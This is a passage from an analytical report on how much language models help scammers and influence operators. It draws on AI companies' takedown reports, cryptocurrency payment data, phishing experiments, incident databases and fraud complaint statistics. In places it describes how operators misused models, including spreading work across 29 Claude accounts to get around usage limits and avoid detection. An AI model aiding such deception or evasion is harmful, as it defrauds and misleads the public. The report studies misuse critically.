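*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an operation it calls Date Bait, which automated more of the work. Scammers, probably in Cambodia, advertised a fake dating and escort service to Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted the men who clicked and sent them to Telegram, where staff and automated messages took over. A human "mentor" then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the men to pay for a series of tasks. The scammers invented fees to justify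 the last and largest payment. In one letter, they demanded 20.5 million rupiah, which was worth about $1,200, though OpenAI converts it to $12,000.

The scammers' own messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either claim. The operation had separate teams for finding leads, receiving them and supervising, so its income is weak evidence of what one person could earn.

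OpenAI thinks targeted advertising was a major reason people engaged with the scam. The scammers aimed their advertisements at men who liked golf, yachts and fine dining. The chatbot may have kept more of those men talking than a tired worker would have, but OpenAI had no similar operation without a chatbot to compare it with.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes another network in Cambodia, probably around Poipet. Its members used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams, and to impersonate police officers demanding fines. Their messages mentioned hundreds of targets and individual losses of thousands of dollars, though these figures are also unconfirmed. The network also used ChatGPT to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs that offered flights, meals and accommodation. Since it was still recruiting people to chat with targets, the model seems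 to have assisted human workers rather than replaced them.

### Whether scams that buy AI tools take more money

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, has published the most direct comparison of scam earnings. It compared scams that had paid Chinese-language vendors of AI tools in cryptocurrency with scams that had no visible payments of this kind. The company's head of cyber threat intelligence presented the results to a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026).

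| | Scams linked to AI vendors | Other scams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average takings per scam | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median takings per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Dividing the daily takings by the number of transfers gives about $138 per transfer for the linked scams and $133 for the others. These figures are rough because they divide a median by an average. They suggest that the linked scams received many more payments of about the same size, which could mean more victims or more payments from each victim.

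Chainalysis compared different operations, so the gap in their takings may partly reflect their size. A gang with hundreds of staff has more money for tools and more reason to buy them, and it would steal more than a small gang even if the tools were useless. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* attributes the gap to AI, describing "the same operation reaching more people".

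An invented example shows that this could explain almost all of the gap. Suppose that large gangs take $5 million per scam, small ones take $500,000, and AI makes no difference to either. If large gangs run 60% of the scams whose operators buy AI tools, those scams average $3.2 million. If large gangs run only 5% of the other scams, those average $725,000. These averages almost exactly match the real ones.

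Two other figures from Burns Koven make a selection effect very likely. Scams that bought phishing kits were 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and scams that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. Fake accounts cost a few cents each, so if buying them multiplied a scammer's income by 238, nobody would run a scam without them. Operations that are already large buy more accounts, and the same effect probably explains much of the gap between scams that use AI and those that don't.

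The comparison can also misclassify scammers who use AI. One who pays for ChatGPT with a bank card has no visible link to an AI vendor, so Chainalysis would count that scam among those without AI. This would make the measured gap smaller than the true difference between users and non-users. The vendors also sell face-swapping and deepfake software, so a real effect might come from those tools rather than from conversation.

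A better test would follow the same scammers before and after they first bought a language model, and compare them with similar scammers who bought one later. Chainalysis may have the payment records to attempt this. Fraud complaints are less useful. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites roughly 4,400 investment fraud complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI in 2025, but the AI could have been a deepfake video rather than a chatbot.

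### AI-written phishing and older people

Researchers can't ethically defraud people, so they usually measure an earlier step, such as clicking a link. Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people, or 11%, clicked a link (95% interval about 6% to 18%). The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received up to three of the phishing emails within a few days, so they may have been more careful than usual.

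The experiment included no emails written by people, so it shows that AI phishing can work on older people but not that it works better than human-written phishing. Someone who clicks also doesn't necessarily lose money. One email offered free coffee at a charity event, which is much easier to accept than an investment offer. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

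Heiding and Lermen had taken part in an earlier experiment that did include human writers. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 54% of people clicked on emails that AI had researched and written, the same as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary control emails. The model saved time for someone who could already write like an expert but gained them no clicks, while it might have added 42 percentage points for someone who would otherwise have sent the ordinary email.

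Neither experiment tested conversation, since each email had to work on its own. The experiments don't show whether a model can keep a suspicious pensioner talking for a month, and no published trial has measured how much money fraudsters make from such conversations.

### Conversation compared with advice and posts

The income formula can be used to compare the three kinds of help. The invented persona takes in $2,400 from 40 subscribers over four months. The table applies the gain from the most relevant experiment to that income, assuming the gain carries over in full.

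| Kind of help | Measured gain | What the researchers measured | Added receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic advice | None on average, about 15% for stronger businesses | Performance of small businesses in Kenya | $0 to $360 |
| Generated posts | None over competent human propaganda | Agreement with a claim | $0 |
| Automated conversation | About 150% (ten installs instead of four) | Installation of a free app | $3,600 |

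Conversation has by far the largest figure, but also the least reliable one. It would match the best result for advice if only a tenth of its gain carried over to payments, but would not increase the share of people who pay if none did. The figure of zero for posts applies to someone who could already write well, and excludes the benefit of posting more often.

The argument that automated conversation makes fraud pay more is stronger when it is based on how many people an operator can talk to. Suppose that 400 of the persona's 4,000 followers write to it. At the dating network's rate, they would need about 2,700 messages a day, more than one person could type. Each follower would need around 200 messages a month, which would take more than three hours to type. At $12 an hour, that labor would cost the operator about $40 for a follower who pays $15. A model can write the messages for very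 little, so the operator can offer personal attention that wasn't worth offering before.

To double the persona's income, the chat would have to turn 40 of those 400 people into new subscribers. That rate of one in ten is ambitious but possible, since these people have already chosen to write. An honest creator could make the same calculation, and some followers might pay even if they knew they were talking to a machine.

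In romance fraud, messaging one target for three months takes about ten hours, or $120 of the operator's time. Even if only one target in 50 pays, the messaging costs $6,000 per victim, and a victim may lose $20,000 or more. These scams were profitable before AI, so cheaper messaging matters less than being able to handle more targets at once. An operator who goes from 70 targets to 500 could take about seven times as much money if the new targets are as likely to pay and one person can handle all the final stages.

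The operator also has to find 500 people who will reply. Date Bait paid for advertisements to attract its targets, while Emily Hart's pictures attracted her first admirers. The benefit of automated conversation depends on the size of the operator's existing audience, so a beginner whom nobody writes to gains nothing from it, however well the model converses.

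## What takedown reports show about reach

Automated conversation helps an operator only if people write to the persona, so its benefit depends on whether operators who use AI find an audience. AI companies publish takedown reports about operations they have found and removed, and many of these reports include an estimate of how far the operation spread. For influence operations, Anthropic and OpenAI both give that estimate as a category on the Breakout Scale.

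### The Breakout Scale

Investigators can trace where an operation's message goes, but Nimmo (2020) argues in *The Breakout Scale* that they can't measure changes of opinion while the operation is running. They rarely know what the operators wanted, and other events move opinion at the same time. An operation first plants its message at what Nimmo calls the insertion point, such as a Facebook group for Texan conservatives. A breakout happens when the message spreads from there to a new community without the operation's own accounts pushing it.

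| Category | What happens | Example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | The message stays in one community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and was dead within hours |
| Two | It breaks out on one platform, or appears on several and breaks out on none | Spamouflage, a pro-China network on three platforms whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
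| Three | It breaks out on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream press covered it |
| Four | Traditional media report or reproduce it | A false Iranian story about Qatar's World Cup preparations, which Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | A celebrity or politician repeats it | The musician Roger Waters calling a Syrian rescue group fake |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | Russia's leak of Democratic Party emails, after which the party's chairwoman resigned |

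An operation can rank in a high category and still have little effect. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and told one side to bring guns, which put the operation in Category Six. Fewer than a dozen people came to that side's rally, about 60 came to the other, and nobody was hurt.

An operation in a low category can still have a large audience. Nimmo mentions a Ukrainian man who ran a pro-Trump Facebook network with his 13-year-old child. News reports called the network "massive", but it fits Category One because it existed only on Facebook and seemed to engage a single community, "albeit a large one".

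That rating would hardly have mattered to a man who wanted clicks. The Patriot Bait Telegram channel, with 17,000 subscribers, would probably be in Category One too. Emily Hart, who was on Instagram and Facebook, would have been in Category Two at most until the press exposed her. A fraudster has little reason to want a breakout, since outsiders are more likely to be sceptical and to report the account.

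*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a similar criticism about political influence operations, arguing that the scale suits those that try to go viral but works badly for those that build relationships or settle into a community. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares several other measures, but AI companies mostly use Nimmo's scale.

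### Twenty-three operations

Anthropic described nine influence operations in September 2026 and rated eight of them.

| Operation | Operator | What Claude did | Category | Known audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | Russian state-directed actor | Wrote daily radio and Telegram content, and helped manage staff | Four | Listeners of an FM station, number unknown |
| French agency | Advertising firm | Wrote or rewrote 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two | Little engagement |
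| Malaysia | Turkish technology company | Built software for about 1,000 fake accounts and rewrote news | Two | No breakout found |
| Russian state media | Individual staff and contractors | Wrote articles, captions and scripts | None given | From about 2,000 views of one post to a broadcast audience |
| Iran | Three state institutions | Wrote campaign plans, manuals, personas and posts | Three | Channels friendly to the Revolutionary Guards, size unknown |
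| Bangladesh | One person | Wrote at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three | Several channels, no wider audience found |
| Iranian exiles | At least four people at opposition media outlets | Wrote posts, profiled people and held conversations as a real activist | Two | The movement's own outlets and a set of private contacts |
| Kenya | One person | Wrote tweets in batches of 50 | One | None found outside the network |
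| United Arab Emirates | One person working for officials | Wrote testimony and dossiers, and supported about 300 fake accounts | Three | Unconfirmed |

OpenAI's cases come from five of its publications. The June edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers the first six operations below, and the October edition adds Stop News and Nine—emdash Line. OpenAI described the next three in February 2026. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers the two campaigns about American technology policy, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers the last operation.

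| Operation | Operator | What ChatGPT did | Category | Known audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneer Review | Likely Chinese | Wrote comments in bulk, 220 of them for one video | Low Three, if the engagement was real | 25,000 likes on two TikTok videos |
| High Five | Philippine marketing company | Suggested themes and wrote thousands of short comments | Two | Five TikTok channels with 6,000 to 12,000 followers each |
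| VAGue Focus | Likely Chinese | Wrote posts and translated messages for nine X accounts | Low Two | No significant engagement |
| Helgoland Bite | Apparently Russian | Wrote German posts about an election | High Two | 1,755 Telegram subscribers and 27,000 X followers |
| Uncle Spam | Chinese | Wrote posts, drew logos and advised on posting times | Two | Few or no likes on most posts |
| Storm-2035 | Likely Iranian | Wrote tweets, about a dozen at a time | One | 150 to 350 views per tweet |
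| Stop News | Russian, probably a marketing company | Wrote articles and video scripts | Two | About 255,000 views for 50 YouTube videos |
| Nine—emdash Line | Chinese | Wrote posts and advised on growth | Two | Little or no engagement |
| Trolling Stone | Network in several countries, partly for hire | Wrote articles and comments defending an alleged cult leader | Low Four | A few hundred followers per page, plus regional news sites |
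| No Bell | Likely Russian user with a manager | Wrote long articles about Africa | Low Four | African news sites |
| Fish Food | Russian network called Rybar | Wrote posts and edited sales proposals | High Three | 57 to over 150,000 views per tweet |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Likely a Chinese company with government clients | Wrote comments and made images | One | Little or no engagement |
| Tech and Tariffs | Likely Chinese | Wrote comments and drew cartoons | One | Little or no engagement |
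| Burke Institute | Russian | Wrote posts promoting a fake think tank | Low Three | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers |

Thirteen of the 22 rated operations are in the two lowest categories, and none is above Category Four. These ratings may slightly overstate the operations' reach, because Anthropic seems to apply Category Three more loosely than Nimmo does. For the Bangladesh and Emirates operations, Anthropic justified the rating by the content's presence on several platforms. Nimmo also requires breakouts for that category, and Anthropic reports none. The Iranian content spread through friendly channels and paid campaigns, which doesn't really count as a breakout either. If these three operations belong in Category Two, the two lowest categories hold 16 of the 22.

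OpenAI first put Stop News in Category Three, largely because British websites seemed to have become its partners. It lowered the rating to Two after the French government agency Viginum and other researchers showed that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add content to those sites without permission.

### The two people working alone

Only the operators in Bangladesh and Kenya clearly count as lone operators. The person behind the Emirates operation also worked alone on Claude, but had a government's money.

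The Bangladeshi operator named the program that generated the stories "fake_news_3.py" and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The stories accused the Awami League's opponents of being foreign agents and of wanting to govern like the Taliban. The operator wanted them "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for their intended audience, rural supporters of the party who read little. Software turned the text into audio and video for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok.

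At 15 headlines a run, the totals imply at least 100 runs of the program. The operator spread the work over 29 Claude accounts, an average of three or four runs each, to get around limits and avoid detection. If inventing and writing a story by hand takes half an hour, the 300 stories alone would have taken 150 hours.

Matching videos appeared on several channels about Bangladesh. Anthropic could not find all the channels that carried the material, gave no viewing figures, and found no sign that the stories spread further. The chosen audience also limited what the stories could achieve, because people who already support a party can't be converted to it. False news might still make them angrier or more likely to vote.

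The Kenyan operator, who used the name Elkins Marketer, had two sets of political tweets. One praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The other claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking up before the 2027 election. Claude kept the tweets to the required length, made drafts sound like ordinary Kenyans and sometimes formatted a batch of 50 so that the operator could copy them all at once. For one retail promotion, every fifth post had a link.

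The operator had settled the political messages before using Claude, so the model mainly saved labour. Someone who writes 15 posts an hour would need three hours and 20 minutes to write a batch of 50. Claude saved about $40 of labour per batch, assuming a wage of $12 an hour.

Nothing suggests that the campaign's tweets had a large audience. Anthropic goes further and concludes that the campaign failed "to reach or influence any real people", which it can't know because it can't see who read the tweets. Local influencers also seem to have been part of the network.

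### Operations that started with an audience

The French agency, LKM Company, wrote far more than either of these people, with 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 for each fake news site. Claude rewrote real news to suit the readers, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different countries. The agency also invented journalists, gave each site a matching X account and used more than 250 accounts to post comments. Most of the articles still drew little visible engagement. In the network's first weeks, most of the fake personas following its X accounts had ties to the Democratic Republic of Congo.

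The Russian operation in the Central African Republic had one great advantage, a radio station. Investigators at All Eyes on Wagner found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded the station, Radio Lengo Songo, in 2017. A Russian speaker in the capital used Claude to write the station's scripts, and also traded places on a Russian training course for airtime on the national broadcaster. Claude also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. It wrote the criteria the operators used to score staff articles, and recommended which employees to keep or fire.

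This is the only Anthropic case in Category Four, but little of the audience can be credited to Claude, because the radio station existed years before the operator could have used the model. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many people listened. A lone operator with the same model and no radio station would be in roughly the same position as the French agency, but with fewer websites.

The operations in OpenAI's two Category Four cases used other people's news sites instead, which is more realistic for someone working alone. In No Bell, African outlets published articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under his name but no credible evidence that he existed, and his photograph matched one of a law student in St Petersburg. One of the operation's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had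 almost none, so the articles probably reached more people than its own accounts.

Here AI may have helped with distribution as well as writing. The user took instructions in Russian from a manager and used ChatGPT to write long English articles that editors were willing to publish. A Russian speaker with poor English would have struggled to do that alone. But OpenAI doesn't know how the similar articles in Trolling Stone got into Argentinian news sites, and an outlet that checks its contributors so lightly might also have accepted a human translation.

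The operators of the Burke Institute, a fake think tank, used an even easier method. They copied articles, so they didn't need a model to write them. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work, some with the wrong author's name. ChatGPT wrote only the social media posts that advertised the site.

### Operators who asked for advice

A few operators also wanted strategic advice. The group behind Uncle Spam asked ChatGPT when to post for the most engagement. Timing had been a weakness for the group, which Meta noticed in 2022 was posting during Chinese working hours, when most Americans were asleep. Most of Uncle Spam's posts still got few or no likes.

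The Nine—emdash Line operators asked ChatGPT how to grow on social media and how to start a TikTok challenge around an existing hashtag about immigrants' stories. ChatGPT suggested the idea, script, music and pictures, and the operators posted the result. The operation as a whole got little or no engagement. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's answers to the operators' research questions resembled ordinary search results and gave the operators "greater convenience, but not necessarily a greater capability".

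These cases are only weak evidence against the view that advice helps a lot. Good timing can't help an account that nobody follows, and these networks had other faults, such as stock profile photographs and material from earlier operations.

The request most like Sam's came from a group of investment scammers, very likely in Nigeria. They asked for step-by-step advice on using social media advertisements to reach wealthy people in Latin America. OpenAI doesn't report how many people the advertisements reached or how much money they brought in.

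### Whether low reach means low uplift

Low reach doesn't show that AI gives operators very little, because uplift is the difference between an operation's reach with AI and its reach without it, and a takedown report contains only the first. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence should be measured as a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened otherwise, and that platform statistics are only a step towards this. For example, if a persona would have had 100 regular readers without a model and gets 300 with one, the model has tripled its audience, but the operation is in Category One either way.

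Nimmo is aware of the difficulty and co-wrote a paper on it. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) calls good policy "extremely challenging to develop" without measurements of what the technology changes.

Even the reach figures are incomplete. AI companies see what an operator writes, but Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see an operation after it goes live. Investigators then have to search other companies' platforms for matching material. This works well for a tweet pasted unchanged but badly for a Bengali story that software has read aloud over a video, so the Bangladeshi operator may have had more viewers than Anthropic could find.

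#### Operations that ended early

Some of these operations might have grown if they had lasted longer. OpenAI thought Sneer Review was "in its infancy", and Anthropic says it stopped the French network before it could build an audience. An account that starts with 100 followers and doubles that number every month would have 1,600 after four months and more than 400,000 after a year, so an investigator who found it after four months would consider it a failure.

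Few accounts grow like that, however, and several operations had plenty of time to build an audience. The French agency registered its websites in mid-2025, and Anthropic's report covers activity that the company stopped from December onwards, so the network probably ran for some months. Stop News's main X account for Africa had 172 followers in August 2025, ten months after OpenAI first exposed the operation in October 2024.

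A ban by an AI company also doesn't remove the operator's accounts on other platforms. After OpenAI banned the people behind Nine—emdash Line, the Philippine news site Philstar.com found part of the network still posting on X, so the operators could have kept building an audience even after losing a writing tool.

#### Cases that never become reports

Anthropic says it publishes the most notable and novel cases it has found, which "aren't typical misuse". This selection probably favours governments and firms with elaborate systems over a student running one fake nurse persona. It doesn't necessarily favour failed operations, since Anthropic would presumably consider a huge audience notable.

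The bigger worry is that successful operators avoid detection. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* argues that Russian and Chinese accounts now behave more like people, partly to escape automated detection. The claim is plausible, though the company has an interest in it because it builds models that look for such accounts. In a discussion published by Lawfare, experts said detection had become harder and cited cuts to the platforms' integrity teams.

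Takedown reports could greatly understate how often operations reach a large audience. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten of 100 operations reach one. Investigators catch only one of those ten, but they catch 45 of the 90 failures because those operators are careless. About 2% of the exposed operations (one of 46) would then be successes, compared with 10% of all operations.

Takedown reports can also overstate how often operations succeed. Nimmo notes that stories which spread on several platforms tend to attract journalists, so a political operation with a very large audience is hard to keep secret. If investigators caught five of the ten successes and only nine of the 90 failures, successes would make up 36% of the exposed operations but only 10% of all operations. The companies therefore seem unlikely to be missing many spectacular successes among operations that need to go viral.

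Takedown reports don't offer the same reassurance about small profit-seekers, who can do well without anyone outside their niche noticing. A journalist found Emily Hart while looking into AI-generated conservative women. Trend Micro learned about Patriot Bait because the operator left his files exposed, and ISD traced the Sri Lankan pages, which had 1.6 million followers and members. None of these cases came from an AI company's takedown report, although all three operators used a well-known company's model.

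OpenAI says the scams it finds range from "lone actors attempting fraud" to organised crime, but the scams it describes in detail are mostly the work of groups. In February 2026, for example, it described people in Cambodia who posed as lawyers and offered to recover money that victims had lost in earlier scams. They used ChatGPT to make a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association. The FBI had warned the public about this type of scam, but OpenAI's main evidence of the money this group took was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT.

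#### What the companies want

AI companies have a commercial reason to play down misuse, and Nimmo designed the scale and helped write OpenAI's 2025 reports. OpenAI also says that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it for scams. That comparison counts uses rather than money lost or saved.

AI companies also have reasons to exaggerate. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes Chinese accounts that criticised American data centres and falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI put the accounts in the lowest category, yet presented them as a threat to "democratic AI" and American leadership. OpenAI is building data centres, so it benefits if people associate criticism of them with China, although it did acknowledge that many Americans have genuine concerns about energy prices. Anthropic can point to low reach as proof that its investigators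 acted in time.

These interests conflict, so they don't show whether the ratings are too high or too low. Outside evidence is more useful, and the available evidence mostly supports the companies' ratings. Viginum's research made Stop News look less successful than OpenAI had thought, and Sadek and Fulde-Hardy at Graphika found that AI had increased the speed and scale of influence campaigns more than their quality.

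### Conclusions that survive

The evidence on production is strong because the companies can read the prompts and count the output. Operators also keep returning to language models, which suggests they get some benefit from them. The Kenyan moved to Claude after trouble with OpenAI, the people behind Stop News and Storm-2035 returned to ChatGPT after bans, and High Five's operators seem to have tried several times.

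Language models may save operators labour rather than bring them readers. Instructions in Trolling Stone required every fake account to post 20 times a day and the operators to send daily progress reports. Someone paid to meet that quota benefits from a model even if nobody reads the posts.

A comparison within Fish Food also supports the claim that AI-written posts don't bring an audience by themselves. The operator asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most viewed tweet had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Nobody assigned the tweets to accounts at random, and some were probably better than others. But the same model wrote them all from the same prompt, so the accounts' existing followers are by far the most likely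 reason for the gap. The comparison would hold even if investigators had missed many other operations.

A beginner is in the same position as the account with 827 followers, or a worse one. This fits the view that attention is scarce, but it doesn't show that beginners always fail. Takedown reports include only two clear lone operators, and neither is known to have found a large audience. Even if those two were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 78% (the one-sided 95% limit). Both also wanted to spread political messages, so their cases are even weaker evidence about someone who needs only a few dozen paying followers.

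## What incident databases and fraud complaints can show

Takedown reports cover few lone operators and hardly any small frauds. Both might appear in incident databases, which collect reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news, or in the complaints that government agencies collect from people who have lost money.

### Who writes the entries

The AI Incident Database is the most selective of the three main collections. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it and number each new incident. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 108 incidents that the editors added between November 2025 and January 2026. Atherton counts another 148 for May to July 2026. The editors also add old events, such as an Indian election video from 2020 in the earlier batch, so the increase isn't evidence of a 37% rise in harm.

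The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a largely automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards reported in the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. One OpenAI model discards AI-related events that seem irrelevant. A larger one classifies each remaining event as an "incident", meaning actual harm, or a "hazard", meaning possible harm. A third uses three of the articles about the event to write a title and summary and identify the type of harm. The OECD does not verify what the articles say.

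By mid-September 2026 the OECD total was about 17,000 entries, more than ten times the number in the AI Incident Database. The OECD total includes entries in which no one lost money, such as a recent one about a study of AI agents that developed their own shorthand in a simulation.

The third collection, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database, so it isn't an independent source. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that a language model sorts 1,600 of these incidents by cause, risk and severity. In an earlier version, described in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, the model put 329 incidents under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, about 27% of the total. At most 97 others involved influence campaigns or any other kind of misuse by malicious actors. The AI Incident Database lists only 193 incidents under the same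 heading. Neither count is dated, so the difference may come from timing, sorting or both.

Judging by their titles, about 28 of the 108 incidents in Atherton's earlier list are scams, close to MIT's share. Most of these scams involve a faked video or voice of a real person, and five feature Elon Musk. One title describes a pro-Russian influence campaign centred on Burkina Faso's leader, and several others describe single political deepfakes.

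Entries are also a poor unit for counting. One covers 5,000 Swedish investors who lost 500 million kronor, and another covers the owner of an Indian play school who lost about $1,080. Editors of the AI Incident Database acknowledge that some entries stand for "thousands of discrete harm events". The OECD's monitor can instead split one long-running story into several entries, because it adds articles to an event for four days and later ones are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event".

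### The entry for Emily Hart

The OECD entry for Emily Hart shows how this process loses detail. The model-written summary covers the basic story and mentions "significant income", but doesn't give the amount or the number of victims.

The entry lists economic and psychological harm, on the grounds that Instagram removed the account for fraudulent activity, "confirming the harm occurred". But the ban confirms only that Instagram thought the account broke its rules. Subscribers who knew the pictures were artificial may have lost nothing, and while others may well have felt cheated, the entry doesn't cite any.

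The entry lists the AI system's task only as "Content generation". It doesn't mention that Gemini recommended the conservative niche, although the "cheat code" exchange made the story famous. A researcher who searched the monitor for cases of strategic advice would therefore miss the best-known one. The summary also leaves out Grok, which made the explicit pictures, so the entry doesn't separate the two models' work.

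### Five more cases

Five incidents in Atherton's list come close to persona fraud. All of them date from 2025 or January 2026.

| Incident | What the title describes | Whose identity | Advice mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1285 | Romance scam that took $600,000 from a British widow | The actor Jason Momoa | No |
| 1287 | Facebook impersonation aimed at the daughter of a man in a coma | Unclear | No |
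| 1327 | Romance scam that took one bitcoin from a recently divorced investor | Probably invented | No |
| 1355 | Donation and influence scams | Real pastors | No |
| 1359 | TikTok influencers selling fraudulent wellness products | Probably invented | No |

Including Emily Hart, there are six cases, and none of their titles mentions advice. The sample is very small, and a title has room for only the main facts. Still, only one of the 108 titles in the full list describes an offender getting guidance from a model, and that was for a hammer attack in Denmark.

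The database does record bad advice to honest users, including wrong financial guidance in Britain, wrong tax guidance in Canada and harmful medical advice in India. In those cases, the people harmed had seen the advice themselves and had a reason to complain. A fraudster who gets good advice is the only person who has seen it, and has a strong reason not to report it.

### The DeepMind study and its successors

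In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues at Google (2024) studied 191 cases that appeared in news reports between January 2023 and March 2024, including demonstrations by other researchers. They recorded what each actor did with AI and, where they could tell, why.

Influencing opinion accounted for 27% of the total, profit for 21%, and scams and fraud for 18%. The paper presents these as shares of cases, but its table adds up to 249 because one case could involve several tactics. Synthetic personas account for 31 of the 249: 12 to influence opinion, eight for profit, four for fraud and the rest for other purposes. Most misuse needed very little technical skill.

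The study has no category for strategic advice. The nearest, "Targeting & Personalisation", covers adapting a model's output to particular people and appears only five times. Marchal and colleagues warn that news reports miss covert operations and harm that is hard to notice. Such reports could therefore miss a persona that covertly earns $500 a month and does little visible damage.

Nobody seems to have repeated the study on newer cases. The closest update is the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, which groups the monitor's stories into 14 themes and tracks how much coverage each gets. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that fraud and scams have made up a larger share of incidents in the MIT tracker every year since 2022. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all the tracker's incidents. This may reflect what criminals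 use, or only that a fake video is easier to spot than machine-written text.

### What victims report

The big advantage of complaint data is that people who lost money file complaints whether or not a journalist is interested. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center and is the first to count those related to AI. It counts a complaint as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence".

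| Type of complaint in 2025 | All complaints | AI-related | All losses | AI-related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every type | 1,008,597 | 22,364 (2.2%) | $20.9 billion | $893 million (4.3%) |
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 (6.0%) | $8.6 billion | $632 million (7.3%) |
| Confidence and romance | 23,159 | 626 (2.7%) | $929 million | $19 million (2.0%) |

The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $39,900, nearly twice the overall average of $20,700. This is mostly because investment fraud, where losses are largest, makes up 19% of AI-related complaints and only 7% of all complaints. In confidence and romance fraud, the average loss was lower for AI-related complaints ($30,400) than for all complaints ($40,100). That category also includes calls in which a scammer clones a grandchild's voice, so not all of the $19 million was lost to romantic personas.

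The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, collects its own reports. According to FTC (2026), losses to romance scams rose by 22% in 2025 to "$1.48 million". The figure must be $1.48 billion, because Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* reports losses of $1.16 billion for the first nine months alone. The FTC draws on nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, so adding its total to the FBI's could count the same victims twice.

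The FTC's quarterly figures show that a few victims account for most of the money reported lost to romance scams. Between July and September 2025, about 11,200 people reported losing $398 million. The average loss was roughly $35,500, but the median was $2,218.

### Losses before and after 2022

Total losses in the FBI figures grew more slowly in percentage terms after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, whereas growth might have sped up if language models had made fraud much more profitable. Losses rose 57% a year from 2020 to 2022, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion, and then 27% a year to reach $20.9 billion in 2025. In dollars, the annual increase grew slightly, from about $3.1 billion to $3.5 billion.

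The pandemic and the cryptocurrency boom may have made 2020 to 2022 an unusual period. But losses also grew by a little over 30% a year between 2015 and 2020, so 27% isn't high by that standard either. This is mild evidence against a sudden jump caused by AI, but AI could still have had a substantial effect, because growth might have slowed much more without it.

Reported losses from confidence and romance fraud grew by 3% in 2024 and by 38% in 2025. Most of the 2025 rise came from more complaints rather than larger losses per complaint. AI may have contributed by letting scammers talk to more people, but a larger share of victims may also have reported the fraud. Complaints that mention AI don't settle how much each factor contributed, since their losses total $19 million, equal to just 7% of the increase.

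### Why none of this measures uplift

The share of complaints that mention AI depends on whether victims notice it. If half the victims of AI-assisted romance fraud noticed the AI and reported it, the 2.7% of complaints that mention AI would imply a true share of 5.4%. If only one in 20 did, the true share would be 54%. Some victims may also blame AI for messages that a person typed, which would make the true share lower than these estimates.

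The FBI notes that total investment losses are far larger than those in AI-related complaints, and concludes that "many victims do not realize" how much AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap doesn't support it, because the gap would look the same if scammers had rarely used AI.

Many victims also never complain. A 2021 study cited by the FTC found that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud reported it, according to PPC Land (2026). Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) tries to correct for this and puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. But its estimates for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are both about seven times the FBI's, so the AI share stays at roughly 4%. Victims who complained without recognising AI are still counted as victims of fraud without AI.

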